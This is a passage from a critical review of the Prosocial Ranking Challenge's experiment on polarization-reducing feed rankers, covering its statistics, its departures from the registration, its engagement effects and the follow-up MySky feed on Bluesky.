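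*Add News* also did not increase news knowledge, its original purpose. The estimated effect was negative (−0.089 SD), though not significant. This may be partly because its Facebook news collection failed just before the midline survey.

The paper also divides the survey results by party, race and gender. The fall in polarization looks similar for Democrats and everyone else, while the decline in the Neely index is concentrated among Democrats. But the survey model, as described, assumes that every group's answers change in the same way over time. If Democrats became gloomier than Republicans after losing the election, that difference could appear as an effect of the rankers. These comparisons need a model that allows a separate change over time for each group.

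### How strong is the polarization result?

The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promised in *Dependent Variables*, updated in April 2024, to control for multiple comparisons on their primary outcomes. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registration lists ten primary outcomes, but the results paper doesn't correct for multiple comparisons.

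The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005. The only primary outcome that clearly remains significant is the decline in the Neely index, which the rankers made worse, with a p-value of about 0.002. The fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, is not significant after this correction. Nor is it significant under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which would require a p-value below 0.01 for the second-strongest of ten results. The registered measure of time on the platforms, summed over all three, is not significant even without a correction.

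Corrections of this kind can be too strict. One could argue for testing polarization separately, since four of the five rankers aimed to reduce it, but the team would have needed to name it as the main outcome in advance. The registration lists it fourth, with no special status.

In defence of the result, the organisers say that they had registered the pooled analysis and that all five rankers have negative estimates. The first point cannot be confirmed from the public registry entry, which does not include the experimental design until the trial ends. The second is weaker evidence because the rankers shared a control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarized, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. If no ranker worked, five negative estimates would occur by chance about one time in nine, compared with one time in 32 if each ranker had its own control group.

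The individual arms were too small for effects of this size. Each could detect an effect of about 0.05 on the index's scale, rather than the 0.1 SD the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had planned for, partly because the method compares people with their own earlier answers. If every ranker had a true effect of 0.027, each would have only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, and one or two of the five would probably do so. Two did, so the results are consistent with all five rankers working equally well. The two significant estimates are probably too high, because an effect of 0.027 could reach significance only if it was overestimated.

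The pooled effect changes little with how long people had to keep the extension to be counted. It is −0.027 SD with a two-day minimum and −0.025 with a two-week minimum. When the team leaves out everyone who used X during the baseline period, the estimate shrinks to −0.015, with a standard error of 0.016, and is no longer significant. This smaller estimate may be due to chance, because the sample without X users is about half the size. It is also weak evidence that the rankers reduced polarization mainly through X, since the estimate stayed at −0.027 when the team excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week.

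### Departures from the registration

Stray and colleagues disclose several changes to their plan. They merged two registered outcomes, meaningful connections and experiences on platforms, into the Neely index. They replaced the engagement rate with a raw count of likes, shares and other actions, because a software fault had spoiled the record of which Facebook posts people saw. They also dropped a question about friends in the other party from the social trust index, saying they had included it by mistake. They report that trust rises significantly either way, but the tables omit the two-question version.

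In the registration, polarization is defined as the sum of the four standardized answers. Taken literally, that would measure how warmly someone feels toward both parties together. The paper instead uses the difference between the parties, which is the standard definition and surely what the team intended.

The biggest shortfall was in the sample, with 3,739 endline responses when the team had hoped for up to 12,000. The team had also planned to report whether effects differed for people who started with more political or toxic content in their feeds, but has not yet done so.

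The team says it added the three winning rankers to the registration before they started. The registry published its latest version on 22 October, more than two weeks after those rankers started on X and Reddit. Publication can lag behind submission, so the team may have submitted the change before then, but the public entry does not show the submission date.

### Whether affective polarization is the right target

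Even a secure reduction in affective polarization might do little for democracy. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood tested this in five survey experiments on Americans (*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, 2023). In four of them, people played three rounds of a game in which someone from the other party appeared either to trust them with a large share of some money or to send them nothing. The trusting version greatly improved feelings toward the other party and made people less uncomfortable about mixing with its members. It did not change their support for democratic norms or bipartisanship, or how they judged their own representatives. Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 8,385 participants (*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, 2023).

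Other researchers disagree. Stray and colleagues cite *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) as evidence of the danger. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms* attributes the null results to how researchers define and measure partisan dislike, and reports a clear effect on support for democratic fair play with a new measure.

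The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* also describes an experiment, conducted in nine democracies, that asked people to list three things they had in common with their political opponents. The exercise generally improved feelings toward opponents by between 3 and 10 degrees. People also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, except in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may be too high for such an exercise to reduce. If so, the null result does not show that polarization is harmless there. But this cannot explain the findings of Broockman and colleagues, who did change Americans' feelings and still found no change in support for democratic norms.

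The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in support for partisan violence. This cannot settle the dispute, because the experiment shifted feelings so slightly that any resulting effect on attitudes to violence would have been too small to detect.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to change political attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they want to make conflict constructive rather than destructive, not to end it or enforce consensus. That aim can also be defended without claiming that it protects democracy, since it is better if people can be friends with those who vote differently. The experiment measured how much more comfortable participants were having friends from their own party than from the other. This gap narrowed by 0.065 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.042, which is not statistically significant.

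## Time spent, comparable experiments and use on a real platform

A company is unlikely to adopt a ranker that drives its users away, so the team also measured how much time people spent on the platforms. Once a minute, the extension recorded whether a participant was using Facebook, Reddit or X, which gave their active time in minutes per day. It collected this data even from people who ignored the surveys, and 5,294 people still had it installed on 10 January 2025.

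Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. These changes are only 12 to 22 seconds a day, but the average participant spent just a few minutes a day on each site.

The team had registered total time spent across the three platforms as its measure. It fell by 0.19 minutes, or 2%. The drop is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of almost 5% to a very slight increase.

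| Effect on active time, minutes per day (standard error) | Facebook | X | Reddit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.30 (0.17) | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.15) |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.37 (0.12) | +0.48 (0.09) | −0.22 (0.07) | −0.06 (0.15) |
| *Diverse Approval* | +0.06 (0.09) | −0.51 (0.08) | +0.01 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.14) |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.46 (0.09) | +0.36 (0.08) | −0.14 (0.08) | +0.06 (0.12) |
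| *Add News* | −0.38 (0.10) | +0.19 (0.10) | −0.04 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.17) |
| **Pooled effect, as reported** | −0.37 (0.13) | +0.32 (0.08) | −0.20 (0.07) | −0.19 (0.11) |
| **Simple average of the five rankers** | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

*Diverse Approval* broke the general pattern by cutting time on X by 17%, and likes, shares and other actions there by about a quarter, even though GPT-4o-mini had rated its posts as engaging to members of both parties. Those ratings may have been poor, or the algorithm may have removed the posts people came for. The second explanation can't fully explain the drop, because *Challenging Stereotypes* also removed political posts and drew on some of the same sources, yet people spent more time on X with it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge acknowledges having no explanation for why time generally fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

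### Pooled figures that seem to cover only two rankers

Stray and colleagues do not mention a problem with the pooled time figures, which are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. The pooled figures are −0.368 on Facebook, +0.319 on X and −0.195 on Reddit, and the Jigsaw figures differ only on Facebook, at −0.369. The pooled and Jigsaw effects on likes and other actions match to three decimal places on every platform. If all five rankers had counted equally, the pooled effect on time spent on X would have been about +0.13, less than half the reported increase.

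The likely cause is the statistical model, although this is an inference from the published formula and not something the team states. The model for active time is

Y_it = α_i + δ_(t,C,d) + β · D_it + ε_it

This model resembles the survey model, but δ is now a separate average for each combination of days since the person's ranker started (t), enrollment date (C) and calendar date (d). The model therefore compares only people who match on all three.

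For example, two people enrolled on 10 August, one in the control group and one assigned to *Add News*. The control participant has no ranker, so the team assigns a notional start date of 6 September, when the first rankers began. The *Add News* participant started on 5 October. On 1 November, the control participant is on day 56 and the *Add News* participant is on day 27. The two never match. Everyone who matches the *Add News* participant got a new ranker at the same time, so there is no untreated person for comparison. As a result, the three late-starting rankers contribute almost nothing to β. The tiny remaining differences could come from people who enrolled so late that every arm started them on the same day.

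This problem does not affect the results for individual rankers, because the team gave the control group matching start dates in those analyses. It does not affect the survey results either, because the survey model uses the same time effects for everyone.

The claim that the rankers reduced polarization without reducing engagement therefore seems to combine a polarization result for five rankers with an engagement result for only the two Jigsaw rankers. For those two alone, the effect on polarization is −0.029 SD. This effect and their effect on total time are both significant only at the 10% level.

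### Did engagement hold up?

The reported effect on total active time also differs from the sum of the effects on the three platforms, although the two should be equal with the same people and the same model. For likes and other actions, they are equal. The pooled effects on active time add up to −0.24 minutes, but the reported total is −0.19. For *Challenging Stereotypes*, the effects add up to −0.25 minutes, but the reported total is +0.06. A cap on very long days could cause such gaps, but the paper does not explain them.

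Chance may also have affected the results more than the standard errors indicate. Before any ranker started, treated participants spent 1.1 minutes a day more on Facebook than the control group and 0.9 minutes less on X, though neither difference is significant. Unusually high or low use tends to move back toward the average, so the treated group could have lost time on Facebook and gained it on X, relative to the control group, even if the rankers did nothing. The team found this pattern on those two sites, but movement toward the average would not explain the fall on Reddit, where the treated group started slightly lower.

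The standard errors may be too small. A few people who start or stop using X for months can shift a group's average, so when an experiment randomises people, analysts usually treat all of one person's days as a single cluster. Stray and colleagues instead used Driscoll–Kraay standard errors to increase statistical power, and did not report standard errors clustered by person.

The total also depends on who counts as a participant. If the team includes everyone who kept the extension for two days, the loss is slightly larger and significant at the 5% level. If it leaves out people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimated loss more than doubles. Party also seems to matter. Time fell by 0.69 minutes a day among people who were not Democrats and hardly changed among Democrats, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. A platform with fewer Democrats than this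 sample might therefore lose more than 2% of its users' time.

These results do not suggest a large drop in use. For the two rankers with significant effects on polarization, *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, the estimated change in total time is less than 1%, although a loss of about 4% would also fit the data. But both rankers cut time on Facebook by about 7%, and a gain on X would not offset that loss for Meta, because Facebook, Reddit and X belong to different companies. Some of the lost Facebook time may have moved to phones, where the extension could not record it and did not alter or delay the feed.

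An earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski of the University of Warwick and colleagues gave reason to expect a loss of engagement. It hid toxic posts, and Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that toxicity increases engagement. Consistent with this, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced likes and other actions by 9% on Facebook, but it increased them by 24% on X. The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because moving a hostile post down the feed is a milder step than hiding it, and this ranker also promoted other posts.

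Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no one can make better for society without making them worse for business. They base this on the rise in time spent on X. If that rise is real, X's own ranker was not getting as much desktop use as it could, and a company in that position could make its feed less divisive without reducing time spent. On Facebook, the evidence points to a trade-off.

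### How the results compare with earlier experiments

The organisers cite other researchers' findings as part of their case that a change of 0.03 SD matters. Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta limited reshares, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements and restored chronological feeds. They found no effect on polarization. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, this had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but none on affective polarization.

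The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that the Meta experiments found no effect because they tested the wrong changes. Reducing posts from like-minded sources brings in more posts from the other side, whatever their tone, while a bridging ranker favors posts that opponents might appreciate. This explanation is plausible, but the Meta experiments may instead have been unable to detect an effect this small, in which case the two sets of results would not conflict.

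Two experiments did find a reduction in polarization. Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, which reduced polarization by 0.96 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts likely to be polarizing lower in people's X feeds, and found a reduction of 2.1 degrees after ten days. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compares its own effect of 1.5 degrees with these results and describes them as the beginning of a replicable line of research.

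The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence interval around the 1.5 degrees contains zero as well as both of the other figures. The three experiments changed different things, so none replicates another. They also measured different outcomes. The figure from Piccardi and colleagues is for warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth toward each party, which also shrinks when people cool toward their own.

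Months of treatment also had no larger effect than ten days did in the earlier experiment, so the comparison does not support the organisers' suggestion that the effects of a new ranker might compound. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because the experiments used different rankers.

In *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood reviewed other attempts to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 degrees, more than three times the effect in this experiment. Most of these attempts were single events, such as watching a video or talking to someone, and the review raised serious doubts about whether the effects last and whether the methods could reach millions of people. Stray and colleagues respond that an algorithm can run indefinitely and reach every user of a platform at once.

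They are right about reach, but durability is harder to judge because the team surveyed people only while the rankers were running. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, but the experiment does not show whether they would continue after the algorithm was removed, or even last for years while it stayed in place.

### Would the effects be larger on a real platform?

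Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarization if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, for three reasons.

The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Participants had to do at least 30% of their browsing on a computer, so as much as 70% of what they saw could have come from the usual algorithm. If the effect is proportional to the share of posts a ranker controls, full coverage would double it for someone who does half their browsing on a phone and slightly more than triple it for someone at the 30% minimum. Even tripled, the pooled effect would be only about 0.08 SD. Assuming proportionality may also overstate the gain, because a second hour of calmer posts might do less than the first, and rankers that read only text can do little with a feed made up mostly of videos.

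Users also influence one another. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that less polarized people like and share less polarizing content, which would make their friends' feeds less polarizing too. The experiment could not measure this effect because it assigned individuals at random, and nearly all of a participant's friends would have been outside it. To measure it, researchers would need to give a new ranker to whole communities and compare them with communities that kept the old one. A platform could do this easily, but it is nearly impossible for outside researchers because they have to persuade each person to install an extension.

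The last reason, potentially the most important according to Stray and colleagues, is that an experiment that changes only what readers see does not capture how ranking affects what people post. A politician gains nothing by changing tone for a few thousand participants, but might do so if every feed on Facebook rewarded it. Clementson (2026) similarly argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that engagement ranking gradually changes what people post because they learn which messages spread.

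When a platform ranks posts by a score, writers respond to the score rather than the quality it is meant to measure. The Jigsaw classifiers reward personal stories and follow-up questions, so partisan accounts might start every attack with an anecdote and end it with a question. If *Add News* ran across a whole platform, 95 outlets could supply up to 15% of the posts in everyone's feed, and the choice of those outlets would become a political fight. Nobody had a reason to game the rankers or lobby over the list of outlets during the experiment.

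The decline in the Neely index could also matter more at full scale. A participant who disliked the new feed could switch to a phone or uninstall the extension, but a Facebook user who disliked it might leave for a competitor and no longer benefit from the ranker. The direct effect of covering phones is probably positive. The effects of users leaving and creators responding could be large, but nobody has measured them for these rankers, and the effect of creators' responses could go in either direction.

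### GreenEarth and MySky

When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced its results, several of its members were already building a ranker for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Their project, GreenEarth, develops open-source recommendation software. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open technology that lets anyone offer a feed to the network's users, so the team needs neither the company's permission nor a browser extension.

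GreenEarth's main feed is now called MySky. In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) explained on 28 August that the old name had made people think the feed was about climate change. The research project, based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, is still called GreenEarth. By the time of the announcement, MySky had more than 60,000 daily active users. That was about 6% of Bluesky's total if Bluesky still had the roughly one million daily users that Willison (2026) reported in April.

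MySky first collects a pool of candidate posts. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show a settings panel in which 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts across the network. The feed then scores each post on how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, and on how constructive it is. By default the two scores count equally:

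score = ½ · engagement + ½ · constructiveness

A final step prevents one author or topic from filling the feed. Users can change all of these settings, including turning constructiveness down until MySky resembles a conventional feed. A panel labelled "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows why each post is in the feed.

MySky's constructiveness score closely resembles *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), it builds on Jigsaw's Perspective API classifiers and likewise rewards constructive qualities and penalises hostile ones. MySky was not one of the five rankers the team tested, however. Half of its overall score predicts engagement, which neither Jigsaw ranker considered, and it selects posts from the whole network instead of rearranging 50 posts a platform has already chosen.

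Stray promotes the feed in AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026) by writing that the experiment showed that bridging feeds reduce affective polarization. This overstates the results. *Uprank Bridging* and *Diverse Approval*, the two rankers that selected for bridging without also demoting hostile posts, had no significant effect, and *Add News*, which had the largest effect, did not select for bridging.

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but only for existing users, and it closes at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February and will not directly help users move to another service. It says it is closing the API because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. If MySky still sends posts to the API, it will need a replacement by the new year. One possible replacement, which Stray has described as coming soon,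 is a language model that scores posts against a written prompt, so that users could describe the feed they want in their own words.

MySky could also make better experiments possible. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent researchers can alter working parts of an open network such as Bluesky, including its recommenders, and study the effects on people using it normally. The GreenEarth team could, for instance, randomly vary the default weight on constructiveness for new users and survey them months later. Comparing MySky's users with other Bluesky users would not isolate the feed's effect, because people who choose a constructive feed probably differed from the rest to begin with.

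A test on Bluesky alone might reveal little about party divisions if most of its users are on the same political side. DiResta and Stray hope to bring MySky to other platforms, partly to reach more diverse communities. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, October 2026) lists open science among the project's aims but gives no figures for the feed's effect on its users.
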